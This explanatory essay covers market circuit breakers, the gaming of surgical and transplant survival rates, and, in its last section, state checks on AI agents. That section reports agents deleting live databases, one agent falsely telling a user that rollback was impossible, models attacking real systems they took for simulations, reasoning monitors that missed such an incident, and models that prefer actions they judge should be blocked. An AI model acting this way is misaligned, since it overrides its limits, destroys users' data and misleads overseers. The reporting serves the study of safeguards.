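On 4 January, the first trading day, the index was down 5% shortly after 1:10 p.m., and trading paused for 15 minutes. Within about seven minutes of trading resuming, the index was down 7% and the market closed for the day. On 7 January, the index fell 5% less than 15 minutes after the opening. After the pause, it reached 7% in roughly two minutes, and the market again closed early. The regulator suspended the scheme that evening, after four trading days.

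*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the halts failed to steady the market, delayed price adjustment and contributed to volatility. The speed of the second fall on both days is consistent with investors rushing to sell before the market closed. On 8 January, with no circuit breaker, the index rose by about 2%.

Investors were also selling because they were worried about China's economy and its falling currency, and because a ban on share sales by large shareholders was about to expire. The regulator announced new limits on those sales on the same day that it suspended the circuit breaker, so either decision could have helped calm the market on 8 January. The circuit breaker probably made the selling worse, but it is impossible to tell from these two days by how much.

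### The magnet effect

As prices approach a threshold, people who expect a halt sell before it, and their selling triggers it. Economists call this the magnet effect. It is a Goodhart effect, because acting on the proxy changes how the proxy behaves.

In 1994, the finance economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam explained how the possibility of a trading halt can make one more likely. Some investors have to trade by a certain time, for example to pay a debt, and would normally spread their sales over the day to avoid pushing down the price. If a halt might stop them from finishing, they sell sooner and in larger amounts, which makes prices swing more and raises the chance of reaching the threshold for a halt. Subrahmanyam also showed that if a second market stays open, traders will move there and prices will become more volatile in that market instead. US halts therefore cover shares, options and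 index futures together.

The magnet effect can occur even when nobody needs cash by a deadline. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market in which investors disagree about what shares are worth, and the optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more. During a halt, an optimist with debts cannot sell if the news gets worse. The optimists therefore reduce their borrowing before the halt by selling to the pessimists, who will buy only at a lower price. Volatility and trading both rise sharply as the market nears the threshold. An earlier version of the paper (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) found that having a circuit breaker makes the market more likely to reach the triggering price.

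An example shows why distance matters. Suppose an investor must sell today. Selling at once costs 0.5% of the shares' value, because a hurried seller has to accept a lower price. Waiting avoids that cost, but a halt would cost the investor 2%, so waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of a halt is below 25%.

If the index moves randomly, with no trend and a standard deviation of σ percentage points over the next hour, the chance that it falls by d points at some time during that hour is

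P(halt) = 2 × (1 − Φ(d/σ))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. On a turbulent day σ might be 2, which gives these results:

| Distance to the threshold | Chance of a halt within an hour | Expected cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1.2% | 0.02% |
| 3 points | 13% | 0.27% |
| 2 points | 32% | 0.63% |
| 1 point | 62% | 1.23% |

The investor waits when the index is three points above the halt threshold and sells when it is two points above. If many investors do the same, their sales might push the index down another half point, which raises the chance of a halt from 32% to 45%. If the selling also increases σ from 2 to 3, the chance rises to 62%. Investors with a higher cost of selling who were still waiting at 32% may now sell too.

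A circuit breaker that has a magnet effect may still do more good than harm. Chen and colleagues found that a circuit breaker can leave investors better or worse off, according to a version of their abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023). A halt does harm when it prevents investors from sharing risks, and it can help when much of the trading is irrational speculation.

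### The four US halts of March 2020

The current US rule had its first real test at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the S&P 500 reached the 7% threshold on four days.

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

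The SEC asked the exchanges to study these halts. They formed the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group, with advisers from large trading and investment firms. They compared the four days of halts with January 2020, when markets were calm, and with the rest of the period from 24 February to 1 May 2020.

The exchanges promptly halted more than 9,000 securities, and every S&P 500 stock was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. On the three days with early halts, the opening and reopening auctions together handled about as many shares as January's opening auctions, so the halts had not driven buyers and sellers away. CME, however, had to halt futures trading manually, and about 4,400 contracts traded in the minute or so before it did.

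The group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Its main evidence is that quoted prices fluctuated less from second to second after trading resumed. In the report's conclusion, the group wrote that this volatility was near January levels, but in the more detailed discussion it wrote this only about exchange-traded products, such as funds that track an index. For ordinary shares, volatility settled at about the level of the other turbulent days that spring. Volatility might have settled without a halt, because it is normally high at the opening and three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening.

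The group also found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. The index kept falling after each halt, and the group took this to mean that the thresholds had not determined where prices settled. On 11 March the index had fallen 6.07%, then rose again before reaching 7%. But the magnet effect is about how people trade before a halt, so the index's movement afterwards is weak evidence against it. The halt on 16 March came after only one second of trading. Only the halt on 18 March followed hours of normal trading, and one case is too few to show whether the effect exists.

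Chen and colleagues disagree with the group because their own empirical analysis supports the model's prediction that volatility rises near the threshold. Both findings could be true, since investors may trade more nervously near 7% even if bad news rather than the threshold determines how far the market falls.

A study by the World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, used detailed records of trades and quotes around the same four halts. On average, it found that returns stabilised, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative after trading resumed. But Investment Executive reports that the study also found wider gaps between buying and selling prices after the halts. Wider gaps make trading more expensive, which conflicts with the claim that the halts did no harm. Exchanges produced or sponsored both of the favourable studies, and neither study can show what would have happened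 without a halt.

The clearest lesson was that limits on futures trading need to be coordinated with halts in share trading. Before the first three halts, S&P 500 futures had fallen overnight to their 5% limit, so traders could not tell from futures prices how much lower shares were likely to open. CME has since widened that limit to 7%. It also now reopens the futures five minutes before shares resume trading, so that traders have a price to go by.

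### Repeated halts in South Korea

In April 2025, after the US government announced broad tariffs, a circuit breaker briefly stopped trading in Japanese share futures in Osaka. The S&P 500 fell about 6% on 4 April without reaching the threshold for a US trading halt. South Korea has since had far more halts than any other major market.

Under the Korean rule described in Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026), if the main index, the Kospi, stays down more than 8% for over a minute, trading stops for 20 minutes and then resumes with a 10-minute auction. The same happens at 15%, and a 20% fall closes the market. The exchange halted the Kospi at least six times between early June and 29 July. The Korea Times' *KRX issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) reported the early June halt, which came just after the opening. News agencies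 disagree about the yearly total. 陈 and 孙 (2026), in *韩国股市暴跌 年内第十次触发熔断机制*, counted the 15 October halt as the tenth of 2026, while The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) counted the 6 November halt as the tenth.

Korea also has an earlier tripwire called a sidecar. When futures on the Kospi 200 index move at least 5% and stay there for a minute, the exchange suspends computerised program trading in that direction for five minutes. *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* (Im, 2026) reports 49 of these pauses on the Kospi by late September, compared with 26 in 2008, during the global financial crisis.

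On 28 and 29 July a sidecar fired in early trading, but prices kept falling until the full circuit breaker stopped the market. Lee (2026), in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*, reports critics' arguments that investors rush to place orders before the pause, and that more orders build up during it and flood the market afterwards. Others told Lee that the market had been overheated and a fall was inevitable. Neither side offered measurements. By then the Kospi had recorded 43 sidecars but only eight full halts, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026), so most sidecars did not lead to a halt. These counts do not give a success rate, because sidecars also fire when prices rise.

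A second trip may not signal a new wave of selling, as the events of 6 November illustrate. The S&P 500 had fallen 4.36% the day before, according to *米国株が急落、S&P500は4.36％安 下落率は2025年4月以来の大きさ* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The Kospi dropped more than 8% within three minutes of opening, and the exchange halted trading at 9:03. After the halt and the auction, normal trading would have resumed at about 9:33. Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (2026) reports that a sidecar fired at 9:34. It could have fired even if prices were rising, because the futures only had to remain 5% below the previous day's close for a minute.

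Korea's experience resembles the US experience in 1997. A threshold that only rare emergencies reach in a calm market will trigger halts often when large daily moves become normal, and traders then learn to expect the halts.

### Spacing, length and advance notice

The gap between thresholds matters most just after the first halt, when everyone knows where the second one is. The gap was about 2.6 percentage points in the US in 1997 and 2 in China, and in all three cases the market reached the second threshold within 24 minutes of reopening. The current US gap is 6 points, and the market did not cross it on any of the four days in 2020. If σ is 4 points in the hour after a halt, the formula above gives a 62% chance of crossing a 2-point gap and a 13% chance of crossing a 6-point one, without accounting for early selling.

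The severity of the news does not explain this difference. The falls of 12, 16 and 18 March 2020 would all have crossed a second threshold at 9%. If crossing it had closed the market for the day, as in China, investors could not have traded during the partial recovery on 18 March.

A longer halt gives people more time to think, but it also gives them a stronger reason to leave the market before it starts. In the earlier example, if a halt would cost the investor 6% instead of 2%, selling at once becomes worthwhile when the chance of a halt is above about 8%. The investor then sells three points from the threshold instead of two. US exchanges have cut their first halt from an hour to 30 minutes and then to 15. The best length depends on whether the market lacks orders, which computers can supply in seconds, or an understanding of an event such as a pandemic, which takes people longer.

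Investors who know the threshold for a halt can sell before the market reaches it. If the threshold were secret, they would still guess where it is, and some might start selling after any large fall. Secrecy would also stop firms from preparing. In 2020 shares reopened fastest after the fourth halt. The working group attributes this partly to practice, although it also helped that every share had been trading normally beforehand. The group wants designated firms to rehearse a halt at least once a year.

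Exchanges can also make a known threshold less frightening by letting trading continue within limits. When a major share in Hong Kong moves too far in five minutes, it can trade only within a fixed price band for the next five minutes. The US has used bands for individual shares since the reforms that followed the flash crash. A band works as an interlock because it blocks trades at extreme prices without stopping the market. Investors who can still sell within the band have less reason to rush, but it doesn't help those who can find buyers only at lower prices.

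## Survival rates as targets in surgery and transplantation

Regulators judge surgery partly by counting how many patients are alive a fixed number of days after their operations. This outcome check measures something most patients want, and death is hard to dispute. But hospitals can influence the count by choosing whom to operate on and deciding how long to keep treating someone who will not recover. They have a reason to do so, because a low survival rate can damage a hospital's reputation or reduce its income.

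### Alarms and scored targets

The carbon dioxide trace is an alarm that shows whether one patient's breathing tube is in the windpipe at that moment. If the trace shows that it isn't, the team acts to save that patient. The anaesthetist gains nothing from a falsely reassuring trace.

A survival rate becomes a scored target when a regulator uses it to reward or penalise hospitals. The rate combines the results of many patients, and the regulator responds to a bad score by acting against the hospital. Because the patients whose deaths lowered the score can't be saved, the target can protect only later patients, by making hospitals improve or by closing those that don't. A hospital gains from a good score whether or not good care produced it.

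A score also needs a cut-off. If it counts only deaths within 30 days of surgery, a death on day 31 does not affect it. Doctors know the cut-off in advance and may act differently as it approaches, much as traders do near the threshold for a trading halt. Better care raises the score, but so does keeping a dying patient alive until after the cut-off, or refusing to operate on someone who is likely to die.

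### Thirty days and one year

Thirty-day surgical mortality is the share of patients who die within 30 days of an operation. *Using a National Representative Sample to Evaluate the Integrity of the 30-Day* (Qiu, Freundlich and colleagues, 2019) reports that the US government, insurers and quality groups all use it widely. One official version, defined in the National Quality Forum's *Measure Worksheet 2558*, counts deaths from any cause after heart bypass surgery in patients aged 65 and over. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs federal health insurance for older Americans, reports it every year. New York has published death rates after bypass surgery since 1989, for individual surgeons as well as hospitals.

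A hospital that treats sicker patients will have more deaths, so most of these scores include a correction for risk. In its simplest form, the calculation is

adjusted rate = (actual deaths / expected deaths) × average rate

A statistical model predicts a hospital's deaths from each patient's age and illnesses. The hospital's adjusted death rate is its actual deaths divided by its predicted deaths, multiplied by the average death rate. Suppose six patients die and the average rate is 2%. If the model predicted five deaths, the adjusted rate is 2.4%. If it predicted only three because the patients were healthier, the adjusted rate is 4%.

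The main measure for organ transplants has been the share of patients alive after one year. Under rules that CMS introduced in 2007, a programme whose survival rate fell too far below its expected rate could face an audit. If the audit found serious problems, CMS could stop paying for transplants there. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported in 2019 that many private insurers pay only for transplants at programmes that CMS approves, and that hospitals charged about $1.4 million for a heart transplant. Over the previous decade, more than 20 transplant programmes had lost federal funding, and most of them had closed. Another 40 had kept it by signing improvement agreements with CMS.

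### Newark Beth Israel

Darryl Young received a heart transplant at Newark Beth Israel Medical Center in New Jersey on 21 September 2018. He suffered brain damage during the operation and never woke up. In October 2019 ProPublica published recordings of meetings in which the transplant team discussed his care and the programme's survival rate.

Six of the 38 patients who received hearts there in 2018 had died within a year. That gave the programme a survival rate of 84.2%, compared with 91.5% nationally for transplants between January 2016 and June 2018. If Young died before the first anniversary of his transplant, the rate would fall to 81.6%.

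One death can make this much difference because heart programmes are small, which also makes their scores unreliable. If each of 38 patients had the national 8.5% chance of dying, about three would die in an average year. But by chance alone, six or more would die in about one year in ten, and seven or more in about one year in 25. So a seventh death would have looked considerably worse to a regulator than the sixth.

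In April 2019 Mark Zucker, who directed the heart and lung transplant programmes, told the team to keep Young alive until at least 30 June. That was the date of the next report from the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, a federally funded body that publishes survival rates twice a year. He also cautioned the staff against offering the family palliative care until September, a full year after the transplant. He called this "very unethical" but said it was for the good of future transplant patients.

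He argued that "you haven't saved anybody if your program gets shut down". Closing a good programme could harm patients who live nearby and cannot easily travel. But donor hearts are scarce, so most of the hearts that Newark would have used could have gone to patients elsewhere. And if the programme was unsafe, protecting its score to keep it open would put future patients at risk.

The hospital also had money at stake. Zucker estimated the cost of an improvement agreement at $2 million, a figure that a transplant consultant told ProPublica was low. ProPublica cites a 2005 estimate of more than $3,000 a day for intensive care, which comes to about $1.1 million a year. According to Zucker, the hospital's administrators agreed to house Young indefinitely "so that he doesn't become a mortality".

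Young's sister Andrea had legal authority to make decisions about his care, but she had to ask for every meeting. She learned in late May that he had a dangerous fungal infection, which doctors had been treating since at least early March. No one consulted her about his future care until late July, ten months after the operation, and even then the doctor did not go into detail about his prognosis or the alternatives.

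The one-year anniversary also influenced other patients' care. The team kept Yosry Awad in hospital over a holiday weekend in May 2019, although three people familiar with his case said he had no medical need to stay. According to his record, he would remain until 27 May "to hit his one year anniversary". The programme's surgeon recalled a lung patient who had stayed until day 366, moved to a rehabilitation centre and died there the same day.

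The team gamed the survival rate without falsifying any record. It continued treatment until the date that mattered to the programme and did not tell the family that they could choose otherwise. Young was alive on 21 September 2019, so it was correct to count him as a survivor.

Survival was also a poor proxy for what Young or his family might have wanted. A doctor at Johns Hopkins Hospital made a similar objection to the 30-day bypass measure in one of the National Quality Forum's *Measure 2558 Appeals Letters*. She argued that the measure treats death as the worst possible result, although some patients and families would prefer death to prolonged suffering, and that it penalises surgeons who respect that choice.

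### What federal inspectors found

CMS investigated after ProPublica's articles and reported in December 2019 that the programme had put patients in "immediate jeopardy", the agency's most serious category of violation. According to ProPublica, the main problem inspectors found was that the hospital had not carried out its own safety recommendations. After a heart patient suffered brain damage in March 2018, the hospital recommended a review of its blood pressure monitoring equipment, but inspectors found no evidence that anyone did the review. Less than a month later, a second patient suffered similar damage and the hospital made the same recommendation, again with no sign of a review. Young had his operation that September, after both recommendations. In all, the inspectors listed ten harmful or dangerous events between January 2018 and April 2019.

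The low survival rate was therefore probably a correct warning of a problem in the programme rather than just bad luck, and the team was trying to keep the rate from falling further.

The inspectors also found that Young's medical record described his prognosis as poor, but they found no evidence that the doctors had told his next of kin. The hospital disputed this, saying staff had repeatedly informed the family of his condition and treatment options. It also rejected the "immediate jeopardy" label and said the inspectors lacked the expertise to judge why patients had been harmed. Regulators lifted the label after the hospital changed some of its policies, and the hospital later made the other corrections CMS required.

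Zucker went on leave and left the hospital in October 2020. According to ProPublica, lawyers hired by the hospital investigated with help from transplant experts and concluded that concern about survival rates had not affected Young's care. Their conclusion is hard to reconcile with the recordings, in which Zucker tied the plan to the reporting date, although the hospital has said that the published extracts lacked context. Walter notes in *Lawsuit accuses cardiologists, hospital of negligence after failed heart transplant* that CMS never accused Zucker of wrongdoing.

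Young died on 12 September 2022. Two years later his sister sued the hospital and members of the medical team for malpractice, as Chen (2024) reported in *A Hospital Kept a Brain-Damaged Patient on Life Support to Boost Statistics*. She alleges that very low blood pressure during surgery caused the brain damage, and that the hospital had failed to act on its own recommendations after an earlier patient was harmed. She also alleges that staff broke privacy law by giving details of Young's case to the media. The hospital declined to discuss the lawsuit while it was in court, and neither side appears to have announced a ruling or settlement since.

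The privacy claim suggests why this kind of gaming is hard to detect. CMS had also criticised staff for sharing patients' information with a journalist, and it noted that the hospital's own complaints line had received no reports about transplant patients. Without the leak, outsiders would have seen only that Young had survived for a year.

### Looking for postponed deaths

If many hospitals keep patients alive to meet a 30-day target, there should be fewer deaths than expected just before day 30 and more just after. Three research groups have looked for this pattern.

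Maxwell and colleagues (2014) studied 595,089 admissions for major heart surgery in a US national sample from 2005 to 2009. They estimated the risk of dying in hospital on each day after the operation, then looked for days when the pattern changed. They found a change at day 6, which probably marks the point where patients with complications separate from those recovering normally. They also found an abrupt increase in deaths at day 30, with no clear medical cause. According to the medical news site HCPLive, they suggested that surgeons may treat patients more aggressively before day 30 to improve the 30-day survival rate, leading to unnecessary days in intensive care.

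The researchers did not specify day 30 in advance, so the method could detect a change at any point. But the 95% confidence interval for its timing ran from day 20 to day 35, so the change cannot be placed precisely at the deadline. Deaths that late are also uncommon. Mazzeffi, Zivot and colleagues (2014), in *In-hospital mortality after cardiac surgery*, found that most happen in the first week. Even a real jump at day 30 would not prove that doctors were thinking about the score, since a month is a natural time for doctors and families to reconsider treatment.

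Hua and colleagues (2017) found no increase in deaths immediately after day 30 among bypass patients in Massachusetts and New York, two states that publish surgical results. Their study, which Qiu and colleagues summarise, tests more directly whether publication leads doctors to delay withdrawing life support, because hospitals in those states had an obvious reason to care about the date. It covers only one operation in two states, so it cannot rule out the practice elsewhere.

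Qiu and colleagues analysed a much larger sample of 1,725,291 surgical admissions to 158 US hospitals in 2010 and 2011. For each hospital, they compared death rates on days 26 to 30 with those on days 31 to 35. No hospital had a statistically significant increase, and they concluded there was no evidence of manipulation.

However, Qiu and colleagues' test may have been unable to find any. They appear to have compared five daily death rates with five others, using only the ranking of the ten days. There are 252 ways to choose which five of ten days rank highest. Even if every later day had a higher death rate than every earlier one, the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least that extreme by chance, could not be much lower than 2/252, or 0.008. Because they were testing so many hospitals, they required a p-value of 0.00029 or less. If this is how they did the test, no hospital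 could have failed it, however many deaths it had postponed.

Combining the hospitals would have made the test much more sensitive. Suppose a hospital would normally have five deaths in each five-day period, and doctors postpone one in ten of the earlier deaths until after day 30. On average, the hospital then has 4.5 deaths before the cut-off and 5.5 after it. That difference is much smaller than the random variation, which has a standard deviation of about 3. Across 100 such hospitals, the figures would be 450 and 550, and the difference would be about three times its standard deviation.

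Qiu and colleagues plotted a survival curve for all their hospitals together and saw no dramatic fall around day 30. This is better evidence against widespread postponement than the separate tests, but a modest effect is hard to see by eye in a curve for 1.7 million patients, most of whom had presumably gone home by then. The data did not include the type of surgery, so other operations could have hidden an effect limited to heart surgery. Both this study and Maxwell's counted only deaths in hospital.

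Postponing deaths past day 30 is probably not common enough to distort national figures much, but Maxwell's result does not rule it out in heart surgery. None of the three studies tested one-year transplant survival, and none could have detected a hospital that treated a handful of patients the way Newark did.

### Turning patients away

A hospital can lower its surgical death rate by refusing its riskiest patients, even if more of them die as a result. Suppose it performs 200 routine operations with a 1% death rate and ten emergency operations with a 40% death rate. On average, six of the 210 patients die, or 2.9%. If the hospital stops doing the emergency operations, its death rate falls to 1%. But if 60% of the emergency patients die without surgery, six of them die instead of four, and none of those deaths count toward the hospital's surgical death rate.

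Risk adjustment is supposed to remove this incentive, but it can do so only if the model includes every risk the surgeon can see. Suppose the model gives a patient a 10% chance of dying, but the surgeon puts it at 20% because of a frailty the model leaves out. Operating adds 0.1 to the hospital's expected deaths and an average of 0.2 to its actual deaths. This tends to worsen the hospital's score, even if the operation is the patient's best chance and the surgeon performs it perfectly.

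The best evidence that this happens comes from patients with cardiogenic shock after a heart attack, when the heart can no longer pump enough blood. Many of them die even with good treatment. *Association between Public Reporting of Outcomes and the Use of Mechanical Circulatory Support in Patients with Cardiogenic Shock* cites earlier studies in which these patients were less likely to have a procedure to open their blocked arteries if they lived in a state that publishes results. States differ in other ways, so this does not prove that publication was the cause. Qiu and colleagues also cite a 1999 survey of New York heart surgeons as evidence that publishing individual surgeons' death rates led surgeons to refuse to operate on high-risk patients.

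The evidence from bypass surgery is weaker. Patients who had the operation in California were just as ill in 2006 as in 2003, when the state began publishing results, according to Medical Xpress' *Study finds public reporting of heart-bypass surgery outcomes in California* (2010). Over the same period, the death rate in the highest-risk group fell by 26%. This suggests that surgeons did not increasingly avoid sick patients, but the study made no comparison with the years before 2003, when surgeons may already have been preparing for publication. In Massachusetts, evidence from 12 years of mandatory reporting conflicts on whether surgeons avoided risky patients. *Publishing CABG results may mean better outcomes* describes a study that found no sign of New York surgeons sending risky patients out of state, which critics there had said was happening.

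Public reporting may still save lives overall. *The impact of Public Reporting on clinical outcomes*, a systematic review, found 22 studies of its effect on deaths, mostly among heart patients. Twelve found an improvement, seven found no significant effect, two had mixed results and one found a slight increase in deaths. Some of the apparent improvement could come from hospitals choosing healthier patients. In one of the mixed studies, deaths in hospital fell for most conditions but deaths soon after discharge rose, so anyone counting only deaths in hospital would have seen an improvement.

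Hospitals can also improve an adjusted score by tampering with the records. Qiu and colleagues describe "upcoding", in which a hospital records patients as sicker than they are. This raises the expected number of deaths, so the same number of actual deaths looks better.

### Deaths that come too late to count

Even when no one is gaming it, a 30-day mortality measure leaves out many deaths. Mizushima, Yamamoto and colleagues (2018), in *Validity and significance of 30‐day mortality rate as a quality indicator*, studied 148,017 patients in Japan who had one of seven operations intended to remove all of a cancer of the digestive system. They treated every death within 210 days as related to the surgery. The share of these deaths that occurred within 30 days ranged from 38.7% after removal of the oesophagus to 53.3% after removal of the right side of the colon.

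Some of the later deaths must have had causes unrelated to surgery, so the measure probably captures a somewhat higher share of surgery-related deaths. But the deaths it misses also differ from those it counts. After stomach operations, for example, leaks where the surgeon had joined the digestive tract were more common among patients who died after day 30 than among those who died earlier. A hospital that was bad at preventing leaks might therefore look better on a 30-day measure than it should.

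A 90-day measure would have captured between 80.3% and 89.0% of the deaths in the Japanese study, and a 150-day measure at least 93%. Longer periods also make it harder to keep a dying patient alive until the cut-off, although Newark shows that a determined team can sometimes do so for a year. But regulators also learn about problems later, and a dangerous hospital can operate on more patients in the meantime.

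For some operations, counting deaths over 90 days instead of 30 may not change how hospitals compare. Mittel, Kim and colleagues (2022) concluded this about bypass surgery in New York in *Use of 90-day mortality does not change assessment of hospital quality*. If every hospital has about the same share of late deaths, a 30-day measure can compare hospitals fairly even though it underestimates how dangerous the operation is.

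Another option is to count every death before discharge, however late it happens. *Treat the patient or the data point?* reports that some hospitals have started doing this. This removes the incentive to wait for day 30, but it gives hospitals a reason to transfer dying patients elsewhere. Even without gaming, the count would miss deaths that happen after patients leave the original hospital, which were a significant share of deaths in a study of five heart procedures reported by MDedge.

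### Changing the transplant rules

In September 2019, shortly before the Newark story appeared, CMS finalised a rule that let transplant programmes keep their federal funding without submitting outcome data. The registry continued to publish one-year survival rates, and CMS said it would still monitor quality and investigate complaints. ProPublica describes the change as part of a wider deregulation effort. The change also addressed criticism that the old rules led programmes to reject very sick patients and usable organs.

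The rule weakened the link between a bad score and a penalty, which should reduce the incentive to game the scores but also the pressure on poorly performing programmes to improve. Newark Beth Israel continued to perform heart transplants, and its one-year survival rate for operations between January 2021 and June 2023 was again below the national average, according to ProPublica.

In 2022 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets US transplant policy, replaced the single one-year measure in its reviews with one for the first 90 days and another for the rest of the first year. The second covers only patients whose new organ was still working at day 90. The split separates problems with the operation from problems with later care. A team under pressure would still have a date to aim for, because the change keeps the one-year deadline and adds an earlier one.

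In 2023 the network added a measure of how often a programme accepts the organs it is offered, compared with how often other programmes would be expected to accept them. A programme that protects its survival rate by refusing imperfect organs now risks a poor acceptance score. The network also adopted a measure of deaths among patients on the waiting list, which counts some of the people who never receive a transplant. A programme can still avoid counting the riskiest patients by never putting them on the list.

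These changes do not address the conflict between survival and comfort care. Regulators could exclude patients who choose palliative care from the count, so that a hospital would have no reason to hide the option from a family like Young's. But hospitals could then relabel other dying patients as palliative to remove their deaths from the score. Qiu and colleagues cite a steep rise between 2006 and 2013 in the share of UK hospital deaths recorded under palliative care as a sign of gaming, though some of it may reflect better care for the dying. To prevent relabelling, someone outside the hospital would have to confirm that the patient or family chose palliative care.

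## State checks on AI agents that can change live systems

A program can count the records in a database in a fraction of a second, whereas regulators may wait a year to learn how a hospital's transplant patients fared. Outcome checks are therefore quick to run on AI agents that work on computer systems, but several of these agents have destroyed data because they could change a live system without passing a check first.

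### An agent that sees only replies

A language model produces only text. To let it act, developers give it descriptions of tools, such as "look up an order" or "send an email", and run it inside an ordinary program. When the model generates a request to use a tool, the program carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. The model then generates its next request, and the cycle repeats until it generates a message stating that the task is finished.

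The agent sees only the replies to its calls, not the database, and those replies can be wrong. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) distinguishes the response channel, which carries the reply, from the effect channel, through which the action changes the world. If the network loses the confirmation of a successful payment, the agent sees an error message. The agent's final report is even weaker evidence, because the model writing it may also have misread the replies.

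### Deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was testing a coding agent made by Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The project was under a freeze on all changes, but evidently nothing in the software enforced the freeze.

In a post quoted by the AI Incident Database, Lemkin wrote that the agent then told him a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version. He found that the rollback worked, but he could have lost his data if he had believed the agent. The agent also said that it had panicked, but it gave this explanation when asked for one, so the explanation is poor evidence of what caused the deletion.

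Replit's chief executive announced better rollback, a planning-only mode for the agent, and automatic separation of development databases from live ones. The separation can work as an interlock, because an agent confined to the development database cannot delete the live one, whatever it decides.

Similar deletions followed in 2026. In April, an agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, used one command to delete the company's live database and the backups stored with it. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. The hosting company, Railway, gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion made on its website, but a deletion ordered by a program took effect at once. Abdelwahab writes on Railway's blog that the company has since recovered the data. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) reports that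 the 48-hour window now also covers deletions ordered by programs.

In July, the Russian news site SecurityLab reported that Claude Opus 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had mistaken a live database for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes a developer's loss in September. In October, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a whole season of a Swedish reality show (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). The backups also failed, and Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* puts the loss at months of work. These press reports don't establish how often agents delete things, and some rest on one person's account. In these cases, the damage depended mostly on whether a usable copy survived.

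### Real systems mistaken for simulations

An agent can also be wrong about whether its actions affect real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic added a fourth incident, bringing the total to seven test runs and four models. The test instructions said the models had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected.

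In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. Its written reasoning kept describing the internet as a simulation. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each tool reply from that run on its own, without the surrounding context, and the copies judged 79% of the replies to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly treated new evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. It could recognise the evidence, but interpreted it differently during the task.

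Anthropic said in July that the models seemed to attack real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they wrote. When researchers replayed part of the Mythos 5 run with stronger signs that the target was real, the model acknowledged that it might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. It still went ahead in about 45% of replays, the same as without the stronger signs. It abandoned its original route in all replays only when told explicitly that the target was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of them.

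Reminders wore off quickly. The model stopped at once in 90% of replays when the latest message restricted it to the systems named in its task. That fell to 55% one turn after the message and 40% after three turns. The effect of an instruction depends on what else the model has read, whereas a program that blocks the connection works the same way on every turn.

Anthropic tested monitors that read the models' reasoning. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident but caught the others. In the Mythos 5 case, the model's reasoning led the monitors to the same wrong conclusion, that the environment was simulated, so they had little independence from the agent.

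Before each test, a simple program could have tried to reach a known outside address from the test machine and cancelled the test if it got an answer. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. But Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and still assumed that the exercise allowed the attack, so a check on permission is also needed, such as a list of approved targets that the agent cannot edit.

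Anthropic investigated its own models and relied heavily on other models to classify what they wrote. It has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, newer Claude models took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

### Judging an action unsafe and preferring it anyway

An agent may also prefer an action that it correctly judges should be blocked. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, gave three open models simulated office tasks in which one feasible action was against the rules. They asked each model whether to allow or block that action, and separately measured which action it preferred to take next. In 60 test cases, the three models called for a block but still preferred the forbidden action 16, 35 and 60 times respectively.

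While the models were choosing an action, their internal activity still contained signs of whether the action was permitted, which a simple classifier could detect. When Chen and colleagues directly pushed that activity towards a "block" verdict, the verdict changed reliably, but the choice of action shifted only 1.0% to 3.6% as much as it did under an equally strong push aimed at the choice itself. In these models, the process that produced the safety verdict had little control over the action.

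However, adding an external "block" verdict to the prompt strongly shifted the models' preferences. The experiment measured preferences among listed actions in small models, so it cannot show how often a deployed agent would act against its own judgement. It does suggest that asking an agent to assess its plan first is a weak safeguard unless a separate program can stop the action.

### Preconditions, postconditions and invariants

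That separate program sits between the agent and its tools, much like the monitor in the Simplex design for aircraft. It can test invariants, preconditions (which must hold before a tool runs) and postconditions (which must hold afterwards if the tool has worked). It reads the database itself when it runs each test, because what the agent read earlier may be out of date.

A test can return true, false or unknown. "Unknown" is necessary because many large systems keep several copies of their data, and a copy may take a while to show a recent change. If the program treated a missing record as proof of failure, it would repeat actions that had already worked.

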